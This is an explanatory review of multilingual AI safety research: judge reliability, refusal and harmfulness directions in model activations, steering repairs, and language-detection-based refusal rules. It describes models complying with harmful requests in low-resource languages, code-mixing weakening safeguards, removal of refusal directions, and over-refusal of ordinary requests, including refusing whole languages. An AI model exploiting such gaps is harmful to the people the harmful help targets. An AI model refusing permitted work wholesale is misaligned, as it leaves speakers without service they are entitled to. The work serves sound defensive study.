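### How reliable automatic judges are

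Most of these figures depend on a language model to judge the replies, and that model can have the same trouble with a language as the models it assesses. Akinode and colleagues compared the labels from three such judges with the majority labels of native speakers.

| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic | Six-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 57.0% | 65.1% |
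| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3% | 75.7% | 67.3% | 64.7% | 62.6% | 69.5% |
| Opus 5 | 72.0% | 73.6% | 69.0% | 67.1% | 60.1% | 68.2% |

The newer judges were only slightly better than GPT-4.1, the judge used for the main results. With errors this frequent, a difference of a few points between two languages may come from the judge.

Judges agree with people more often when they only have to decide whether a reply is safe. GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators gave the same verdict on 93% to 97% of replies in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The evaluators used Google Translate for most of the languages, so they and GPT-5.2 could have missed problems that a native speaker would notice. A judge can also identify safe replies accurately but still be unable to tell a refusal from a garbled reply.

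People probably agree with a judge more often when they review its labels than when they label from scratch. The TukaBench annotators labelled from scratch, while the AfriGuard reviewers assessed labels that the judge had already assigned. The AfriGuard reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of those labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. Azime and colleagues did not report this check for the other seven languages, which include Wolof and Twi, the two with the least web text.

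Scores for linguistic quality need particular care. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir. Their scores correlated moderately for grammar (0.462) and coherence (0.334), but only weakly for correct use of the language (0.162, not statistically significant). The model judges also used a narrower range of scores, and they ranked the much older GPT-2 above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B on language, whereas native speakers ranked it below. Small differences in AfriGuard's linguistic scores may therefore not be real, though the large ones probably are.

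Many researchers do not check their LLM judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 multilingual research papers and found eight that reported no check of the judge against human or reference labels, including three that used it on low-resource languages. Other papers validated the judge only in English. The review also warns that models tend to overrate their own output. GPT-5.6 Luna, the top scorer on AfriGuard, comes from the same family as the model AfriGuard uses as a judge, so its lead may be somewhat exaggerated.

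Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are even harder to judge. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the government institutes' companion report, one judge's labels differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another's differed in 23% to 41%. One judge labelled an outcome an "outright refusal" even though it had recorded that the agent had started the task.

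### Judges that block the material

A judge model has to read harmful requests, and its own safety measures may stop it from returning a verdict. Azime and colleagues retried each blocked judgement up to three times and still got no verdict for many of them.

| Judge | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Harmless, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 10.8% |
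| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The table gives the share of judgements that failed or that the model blocked. Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked seven times as many harmful prompts in African languages as in English, so a comparison based on its remaining verdicts would use different prompts in each language. If Gemini tended to block the most harmful material, the comparison would also miss the most serious failures. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol mainly because it blocked almost nothing, so it is not necessarily the most accurate judge.

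### A small refusal detector

A small classifier that only recognises refusals needs less compute to run and does not block harmful text. Azime and colleagues trained one on AfriGuard, which they also used to train a guard model and fine-tune language models. The classifier takes a prompt and its reply and labels whether the reply is a refusal. It scored above 90 F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, in both English and the African languages, while an older multilingual detector scored below 70. The older detector processes at most 512 tokens, so it can miss the end of a long reply, and its developers did not train it specifically for African languages.

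This result may overstate how well the new detector classifies replies. In AfriGuard, every harmful prompt comes with a refusal and every harmless prompt with a helpful answer. Grok 3 originally wrote both kinds of reply. A detector could score well by recognising harmful prompts, without using the replies. A harder test would include harmful prompts that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

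When the researchers ran both detectors on replies from other models, the new one flagged more refusals in African languages. They suggest that its longer input limit partly explains this, but they did not compare its labels in detail with the judge's or with human labels. The new detector also has only two labels, so it has to classify a garbled reply as either a refusal or a helpful answer.

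## Whether the model recognises the harm it fails to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, the cause may be either of two failures, which look the same to the user. In a representation failure, nothing in the model's activations marks the Amharic request as harmful. In an action failure, the activations mark the request as harmful, but this does not trigger a refusal.

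A representation failure calls for further training to teach the model more of the language or how people express harm in it. An action failure may need only an adjustment to how strongly the model responds to a harm signal it already has. Aziz and colleagues argue that action failures explain much of the refusal gap in the models they tested, and they based their repair on this explanation. Other researchers have found that the signal is much weaker in some of the same languages.

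### The harmfulness direction

As a model reads a request, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. If harmful requests tend to land in one region of this space and harmless requests in another, the harmfulness direction points from the harmless region to the harmful one.

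Aziz and colleagues calculate the direction from the activations at the last token of each request, at one chosen layer. Let μ_H be the average of these activations over a set of harmful requests, and μ_N the average over a set of harmless ones. The direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, so v always has length 1. A request x with activations h(x) then has the harmfulness score

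s(x) = h(x) · v,

which is its projection onto the direction. To calculate it, multiply each activation by the matching entry of v and add up the results.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and that harmful English requests average (6, 8) and harmless ones average (1.2, 1.6). The difference is (4.8, 6.4), and dividing it by its length, 8, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10 and the harmless average scores 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2. In another language, the harmful average is (4, 2), which scores 4, and the harmless average is (3, −1), which scores 1. The model refuses any request that scores above 6.

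| Language | Harmful score | Harmless score | Refused at a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 2 | Harmful only |
| Other language | 4 | 1 | Neither |

The model never refuses in the other language, even though its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A threshold of 2.5 would fix this, as would adding 3 to every score in that language, which would raise the scores to 7 and 4. Adding 6 would raise them to 10 and 7, and the model would refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. If both kinds of request scored 4, no threshold would help, because the model would not represent the difference between them, at least along this direction.

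Real requests vary around these averages, and models have no single explicit threshold. Researchers therefore often measure how well the scores separate harmful from harmless requests with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the AUC unchanged, even if harmful requests then score too low to be refused. A language can therefore have a high AUC while the model refuses almost no harmful requests in it.

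### Whether languages share the direction

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the refusal direction across 14 languages. They machine-translated English prompts to build a dataset, PolyRefuse, and calculated a direction for each language. The directions were nearly parallel. When the researchers added the English, German or Thai direction to the activations of three models, compliance with harmful requests fell to almost zero in most languages. Researchers have also found that removing the direction sharply reduces refusal across languages, which is causal evidence that models use it.

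Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Yoruba was the only language in the set with very little data, so it was unclear whether the direction works in low-resource languages generally.

Ivanova tested this by translating PolyRefuse into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and adding the English direction to Qwen2.5-14B. The table's separation column gives the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters. English scored 0.356.

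| Language | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.046 |

Adding the English direction eliminated 96% of harmful compliance in Belarusian but only 53% in Tajik and Bashkir. The absolute fall was larger in Tajik (49 percentage points) and Bashkir (47) than in Belarusian (23), so the direction has some effect in all three. These figures cover only harmful prompts, so they do not measure how many harmless requests the model would also have refused.

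Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little reliable effect on refusal in any of the four languages, including the one they came from. The choice of layer may partly explain this. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction aligned better with the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at layers 20 to 25. A researcher who checks only one layer can therefore miss a signal present at another.

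Adding a direction shows that a model can refuse in Tajik when the signal is strong enough, but the researcher supplies that signal, so the experiment does not show that a harmful Tajik request would produce it by itself. A fall in harmful replies also does not prove that the added direction represents harm. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports a similar experiment in which steering along a direction associated with the model's default assistant persona reduced harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9% across nine languages. Directions taken from English worked about as well as those taken from each language itself.

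### Looking for the signal in low-resource languages

To find out whether requests produce the signal on their own, researchers need to examine the activations before changing them. Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested three open models.

| Harmful refusal rate | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
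| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models still answered most harmless requests in the low-resource languages, refusing about 10% on average. But the judge, GPT-4o mini, was told to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some of the fall in refusals of harmful requests reflects replies that happened to be unhelpful rather than harmful help.

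Aziz and colleagues then calculated a single direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the weakest low-resource cases. Several model-language pairs had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. Scores for harmful requests tended to be lower in low-resource languages, as in the invented example, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to maximise refusals. An action failure would produce this pattern.

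Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They built LoDNA, a dataset of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each prompt has a literal translation, corrected by native speakers, and a version that native speakers reworded to suit local usage.

They measured how much of the English signal each language retained. Let r_en be the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless English prompts, without dividing by its length, and let r_L be the same difference in language L. The retained component is

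100% × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en).

It is 100% if harmful prompts in L move the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. It is 0% if the prompts in L do not move the activations along that direction, and negative if they move them the opposite way.

Oppong and colleagues calculated this at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For literal translations, the retained component was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. Locally reworded prompts produced a similar overall pattern, with Swahili in Llama at 27.7%.

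### Whether the findings conflict

Ivanova mostly agrees with Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues limited their claim to safety-aligned languages, where the model already refuses reliably, and Ivanova found that the English direction works less well outside that group. They also agree that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly in most other languages than in English.

However, poor separation does not fully explain the failures. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had a higher separation score in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), but complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. They suggest that the Yoruba score was high because the harmful requests clustered tightly, even though they were not far from the harmless ones.

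The results from Aziz and colleagues and from Oppong and colleagues are harder to reconcile, but they differ partly because the two groups measured different things. In the invented example, the gap between harmful and harmless scores is 8 in English and 3 in the other language, so the retained component is 3/8 = 37.5%, but the scores are still perfectly separable. The retained component can therefore be low while the AUC is high, provided that scores within each group do not vary much.

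A negative retained component means harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found this for Amharic in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but Aziz and colleagues found that the same two models separated harmful from harmless requests in Amharic. The two teams used different layers (16 and 10 in Llama), and Oppong and colleagues used an English direction, whereas Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages.

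The choice of harmless prompts probably matters more. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same prompts in every language, while Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a different source for English than for the African languages. The Twi prompts came from a collection of parallel sentences and the others from general instruction datasets. The difference between harmful and harmless averages in Twi may therefore reflect subject and style as well as harm, and in a different way than in English. The models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which Oppong and colleagues acknowledge may distort the measurements.

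A model's replies can be hard to interpret. Oppong and colleagues describe a Swahili reply in which Mistral offers to find a buyer for stolen goods. They present it as evidence that the model understood the request and failed only to refuse it, but their annotation of the same example describes the model's understanding as limited.

The evidence from Aziz and colleagues has a weakness too, because their classifiers might separate harmful from harmless prompts by topic or phrasing. The harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and translation would carry these differences into every language. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from other benchmarks, and the best one for Gemma reached 93% accuracy on MultiJail, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts in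 this test still came from PolyRefuse, so the classifier could have relied on topic or phrasing here as well.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a model's activations detected harmful requests with over 98% accuracy on familiar data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new datasets. Even when a classifier can decode a label from the activations, the model may not represent harm as such or use that information.

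Matched pairs give a fairer test, because each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject and in similar words. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, on 100 such pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions in English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, with a length of 22 to 25 compared with 37.4 in English. On the measure that Oppong and colleagues used, these figures work out to a retained component of roughly 53% to 60%.

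This supports the idea of an action failure, but the model's developers had specifically trained it on these languages, and the signal may be much weaker in languages with less data. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also used matched pairs, and found that harm remained decodable in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, but that in Yoruba and Zulu it became close to undetectable in the late layers of all three models tested.

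That result does not directly contradict the finding of Aziz and colleagues, because Yoruba requests could still produce a usable signal at the middle layers they chose. But it suggests that representation failures become more common as data becomes scarcer. Action failures explain the gap well in languages that a model handles moderately well, while both kinds of failure probably occur in those it handles worst. Aziz and colleagues' title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, is stronger than their conclusion that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures.

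### Where the link to refusal breaks

Kompella and Mahajan also found that the harm signal in Sarvam-30B was clearest in the middle layers, while the change in activations that accompanied a refusal grew towards the last layer. The activation changes for harm and refusal were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. Detecting harm and refusing are therefore separate steps in this model, although the first can influence the second.

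Adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, raised the probability of refusal words, but the effect disappeared by the last layer. When the direction was added again for each new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of those harmful requests.

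The model's architecture may explain the gap. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised components, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts most associated with harmful requests at each layer. Each Indian language shared five to seven of these with English in the middle of the network, but only zero to two at the last layer. A shared signal therefore passes through increasingly separate parts of the network, and the parts used for one language may produce refusals less reliably than those used for another. The researchers propose this as a possible explanation but have not tested it directly.

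Another way to raise refusal was to halve the output of the last layer's attention component, which pushed against refusal. This made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and wrongly refuse one of 35 harmless ones, with only a small loss of fluency. Strengthening the components that push towards refusal worked poorly because it degraded the text.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

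Adding the harmfulness direction to every request would also make a model refuse harmless ones. Two earlier methods steer selectively to avoid this.

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, comes from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It uses one vector, c, to detect harmful requests and another, v, to produce refusals. The method compares a request's activations h with their projection onto c, and changes them only if the similarity passes a threshold θ:

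h′ = h + αv if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise.

α sets the strength of the change, and at some layers the comparison is reversed. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful English prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones.

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the strength of steering from one request to the next. It uses two directions. It calculates the rejection direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, and the other by comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answered. The position of a new request along each direction determines how strongly to push towards refusal and how strongly to push back towards answering. The researchers fitted these rules to examples for which they had recorded how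 much steering was needed. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 38% to 92%, and the model answered slightly more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Both methods may misjudge requests in Khmer or Amharic if scores in those languages are systematically lower.

### Recalibrating the signal for one language

The repair by Aziz and colleagues keeps the direction from high-resource languages but recalibrates the decision about when to use it. It works as follows:

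1. Calculate a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages, at the layer where the direction has the greatest effect on refusal. This is layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.
2. Combine the ten directions into a rank-10 subspace, a space with ten axes that contains all of them. Project each request's activations onto these axes, so that ten coordinates replace several thousand numbers.
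3. Train a logistic classifier on the coordinates. It gives each coordinate a weight and adds them up to produce a score, g(x) = w · z(x) + c, where z(x) contains the ten coordinates. The training set has 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples from each high-resource language.
4. Add 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and choose the threshold τ that gives the highest F1.
5. When a new request arrives, classify it once. If g(x) is above τ, add the pooled direction to the activations as the model writes its reply. Otherwise, suppress the direction to make a wrongful refusal less likely.

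The researchers set the strength of the addition, λ, without tuning it for each language:

λ = (upper quartile of harmful scores) − (lower quartile of harmless scores),

with both quartiles taken from the high-resource languages. If these were 11 and 1 in the invented example, λ would be 10. A harmful request scoring 4 would rise to 14, well above the refusal threshold of 6. But a harmless request scoring 1 would rise to 11 if the classifier mislabelled it, and the model would wrongly refuse it. With an addition this large, the method's selectivity depends mainly on the classifier.

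Unlike permanent weight edits, this method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It needs 64 labelled examples for each language, which someone has to write or check, though examples from one low-resource language sometimes work for another. For Gemma, the classifier's average F1 was 0.91 whether the calibration examples came from the target language or a different low-resource one. For Llama, it fell from 0.80 to 0.63 when the languages differed.

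### How well the repair works

Aziz and colleagues tested the repair in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table gives average refusal selectivity in percentage points.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
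| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Accuracy on a multilingual test of general knowledge barely changed.

Llama is the one model for which high-resource data was not enough. Without target-language examples, the repair made it less selective than the unmodified model. In Khmer, for example, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. A badly set threshold can cause this, because the method suppresses the direction in any harmful request it misclassifies as harmless. A developer who applied the repair to a new language without testing it there could therefore weaken protection.

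Given the same data, CAST had an average selectivity of 33.6 and AdaSteer 6.8, compared with 54.5 for the new method and 34.0 for the unmodified models. CAST raised refusal of harmful requests to 51.9% but also raised refusal of harmless ones to 18.3%, so its selectivity was no better than that of the unmodified models. AdaSteer made the models refuse 52.8% of harmless requests.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdaSteer, because its score of 6.8 depends partly on how Aziz and colleagues adapted it to the new data. When they tested it with its original training data, their results for individual languages averaged about 29, which is far higher but still below the unmodified models.

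The new method also added less delay than CAST or AdaSteer. It increased the time to generate a reply by 0.7% in Gemma, 1.8% in Qwen and 2.2% in Llama, compared with 3.4% to 13.6% for CAST and 8.7% to 10.1% for AdaSteer.

### What still fails

After the repair, the models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests in the six languages. Aziz and colleagues divided these failures into cases where the classifier labelled the request harmless and cases where it labelled the request harmful but adding the direction did not produce a refusal.

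| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier caught it, but the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

Better calibration could prevent most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's. Of the harmful requests in Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% as harmful, but Qwen refused only 32.2%. Some of the other replies may have been garbled, which the judge did not count as refusals. The added signal may also not have reached the later layers that produce a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan observed this in Sarvam-30B when they added the direction only once.

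The repair can also add to existing over-refusal. Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba before the repair with target-language examples and 48.6% after it. Its refusal rate for harmful Yoruba requests doubled from 43.5% to 87.2%, but a system that refuses nearly half of ordinary requests would be of little use to Yoruba speakers.

The repair also works less well on harms that depend on local knowledge. Aziz and colleagues tested it on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The repair raised the refusal rate on these prompts from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. The classifier missed only about 5% of the prompts. But on prompts about regional sensitivities, Qwen failed to refuse 39.4% and Llama 49.8% even after the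 classifier had flagged them and the method had added the direction. Both rates were about 12 points higher than on the benchmark as a whole.

The refusal rates may be slightly too high. When people checked 600 of the judge's labels in the six low-resource languages, they agreed with 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had counted a reply as a refusal and the person had not.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ivanova's model has 14 billion, and the models Kompella and Mahajan tested have about 30 billion. All are far smaller than the strongest commercial systems, which may handle harm in low-resource languages differently. The repair requires access to the model's activations, so outside developers cannot use it on closed models.

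## Refusal rules that depend on the detected language

A developer who cannot change a model's activations can still change how a request is handled before the model answers it. A language rule bases that handling on the request's detected language. The simplest rule refuses every request in a language the developer has not tested, while milder rules add checks or restrict only some topics.

### Five kinds of rule

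All five rules need a language detector, which returns a label and usually a confidence score. They also need a list of languages in which tests have shown that the system's protection works. The table calls these languages "supported".

| Rule | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| Refuse unsupported languages | If the language is not on the list, decline and tell the user which languages are. |
| Apply a stricter threshold | Look up the threshold for the language. Refuse if the request's harm score is above it. |
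| Use another checker | If the language is unsupported, send the request to a translator or a multilingual guard model. Refuse if the second check finds harm. |
| Limit high-risk topics | If the language is unsupported and a classifier flags a topic such as biological weapons, decline. Otherwise answer as usual. |
| Reply in a supported language | If the language is unsupported, have the model answer in a supported one, and check the reply with a filter that works in that language. |

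If the second checker is accurate, a wrong language label under the third rule only delays the answer to a harmless request. Under the first rule, the user gets no answer. A stricter threshold helps only if harm scores in the language still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Replying in a supported language makes the reply easier to check, but it doesn't help the model understand the request, and the user may not be able to read the answer.

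Developers also need to decide what to do when the detector is unsure. Refusing every uncertain request would block many short messages in English, while treating them all as English would let through many requests in the affected language. Sending them to a second checker avoids both problems but adds some delay.

A rule that suits one model may not suit another. Vij and colleagues found that the two models they tested differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili within a single harm category. A developer who changes models therefore needs to retest the list of supported languages.

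### How well detectors identify low-resource languages

Many detectors use fastText, an open-source text classifier. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, describe how it works. It turns each word into a vector, using the word itself and the short letter sequences inside it, and averages these vectors to get a single vector e for the text. The probability of language l is then

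P(l) = exp(b_l · e) / Σ_k exp(b_k · e),

where b_l is a vector that the detector has learned for language l, and the sum covers every language it knows. These probabilities always add up to 1. A request in a language the detector has never seen therefore still gets the label of some language it knows, which may be a supported one.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on web text in 109 languages and varieties, labelled by volunteers who speak them. GlotLID, which covers more than 2,000 languages, had the highest average F1 on the full set, at 60.4 out of 100. On the 96 languages in the set that it covers, it scored 68.6, compared with 96.5 on clean, professionally translated text. CLD2, an older tool, scored 79.3, but only on the 68 languages it covers. Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers found most of the text with existing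 detectors and so missed text that no detector recognised.

Accuracy also depends on how much data is available for a language. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) groups results by Joshi class, where class 0 has the least data. The table gives GlotLID's average F1 on three kinds of text.

| Joshi class | Clean translated text (FLORES) | Children's stories (Bloom) | Varied text, mostly low-resource languages (SMOL) |
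|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.1 | 62.5 | 55.3 |
| 1 | 98.4 | 91.2 | 68.3 |
| 2 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 85.9 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 71.6 | 72.7 |

A rule for a class 2 language such as Yoruba or Zulu could therefore work fairly well on full sentences, but a rule for a class 0 language would often fail to apply to text in that language. The drop in class 3 may not mean much, since the varied-text set includes only two class 3 languages and the story set is small.

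A general-purpose language model does not necessarily identify languages better than a dedicated classifier. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on 76 widely covered languages (91.8 against 93.5) but scored far lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). GlotLID's lead is probably exaggerated, because the test included Bible text, which is also GlotLID's main training material for many rarer languages.

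### Where detection fails

Language detectors are less reliable on short text. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a full sentence but only 0.31 for a single word. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Training a smaller detector on single words as well as sentences raised the single-word figure to 0.50. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026) points out that "ja" is a word in more than ten languages, and suggests that checking for an unexpected script can be more practical. That would work for Amharic or Khmer, but not for Swahili or Yoruba, which share the Latin alphabet with English.

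Closely related languages are also hard to tell apart. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) contains sentences that are correct in both languages of a pair, such as Portuguese and Galician. GlotLID labelled 97% of the Portuguese–Galician sentences as Portuguese and 2% as Galician. It labelled 83% of the Czech–Slovak sentences as Czech, but fastText's own detector labelled 62% of them as Slovak. A rule for Galician could therefore miss many short Galician requests, and changing the detector could change which users a rule affects.

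The opposite error matters more when the related language is much more common. *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that precision on a test set with equal amounts of each language does not hold on the web. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests in Galician and 200,000 in Portuguese. Its detector recognises 95% of the Galician requests and mislabels 1% of the Portuguese ones as Galician. On a balanced test, 99% of the requests labelled Galician would be Galician. On this service, 950 would be Galician and 2,000 Portuguese, so 32% of the Galician labels would be correct. A rule that refused requests labelled Galician would refuse more than twice as many Portuguese requests as Galician ones.

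Many people write languages such as Hindi informally in the Latin alphabet, with no fixed spelling. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier systems identified India's official languages with nearly 99% accuracy in their own scripts, but just over 80% when romanised. Romanised Hindi and Urdu are especially easy to confuse because they share so much vocabulary. Benton and colleagues raised the best F1 from 74.7 to 88.2 by training on generated text that spelled the same word in different ways, along with some real romanised text from the web. Detectors without such training can fail completely. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian text to Latin letters, three of the four detectors they tested scored zero.

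Mixed-language text is harder still, partly because of the formula above. If the combined scores for English and Swahili are 6 and 3, English gets 95% of the probability and Swahili 5%, even though both languages are present. Ojo and colleagues took each detector's top two languages for sentences that mixed two. Most detectors almost never identified both, and the best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. Mixing languages can also weaken a model's own safeguards, according to earlier research cited by Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*

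Radoła and colleagues developed a method that works better on mixed text. It assigns a language to each word, choosing the combination with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for each language used. Without the penalty, it would find a second language in almost every sentence. With the recommended settings and their improved detector, the method identified exactly the right languages in 54% of mixed sentences and 88% of single-language ones. An earlier method using GlotLID did so for 30% and 76%. The new method took about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer, which could be too slow for a busy service.

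### Published lists and rules in use

Several companies publish lists of supported languages. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers the safety filters that Amazon's cloud business offers to developers. AWS warns that the filters are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. The list for the main harmful-content filter has 84 entries, some of which are the same language in different scripts. AWS has tested the filter for all 84 entries and tuned it for 17 of them.

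Each filter has its own list of supported languages. The list for the filter that blocks developer-chosen topics includes Amharic, Hausa, Igbo and Zulu, but the list for the harmful content filter does not. Yoruba is on neither list. The filter for specific words supports only English, French and Spanish. A developer who checks only one list could wrongly assume that all the filters support a language. The lists show which languages the filters work in, and the developer decides whether to refuse requests in other languages.

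Google has blocked some text because of its language. Its *Safety and content filters* includes a code for prompts blocked for miscellaneous reasons, with a note that its Gemini service does not support all languages. The documentation for React Native Firebase, a toolkit for building mobile apps, also lists a code for replies flagged for using an unsupported language. Neither page gives the detection method or its error rate.

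Users have reported mistakes with rules of this kind. In *Unsupported language when certain names are present*, quesadillavirus described using an earlier Gemini model to sort the names of bacteria and fungi. The model handled thousands, but failed on some Latin species names, such as *Vibrio splendidus*. In *Gemini blocks specific language (which it knows, kannada)*, POORNIMA reported that Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 had stopped replying in Kannada, a major language of southern India. Someone replied that the model almost certainly understood Kannada, but Google had not put it on the supported list. These are individual complaints about old models, so they do not show how often current ones make such mistakes.

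A rule can also depend on a device's language setting instead of the language of the request. In *Apple Intelligence language*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an app developer reports that setting a device to Catalan turns off Apple's on-device model, so the app cannot use it even for prompts in English or Spanish.

### The cost of refusing a whole language

Suppose a model receives a million requests in a low-resource language, of which 0.5% (an assumed rate) are harmful. That makes 5,000 harmful requests and 995,000 harmless ones. The model already refuses 44% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, close to the averages that Aziz and colleagues measured in low-resource languages.

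The model therefore refuses 2,200 harmful and 99,500 harmless requests before any rule applies. Refusing the whole language would stop 2,800 more harmful requests and turn away 895,500 more harmless ones, or about 320 harmless requests for each harmful one. In general, this ratio is

(1 − p)(1 − f) / [p(1 − h)],

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, h is the present harmful refusal rate and f is the present harmless refusal rate. The result depends heavily on p. If 5% of requests were harmful, the ratio would be about 31 to one, and if 0.1% were, it would be about 1,600 to one.

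The true ratio is probably higher than 320 to one. Some of the 2,800 requests would have received garbled replies that helped nobody, so refusing them prevents no harm. The calculation also assumes perfect language detection, but a real detector would mislabel some requests in other languages, and the rule would refuse those too. Someone seeking harmful help might also switch to another weakly protected language, which a user who speaks only the refused language can't do.

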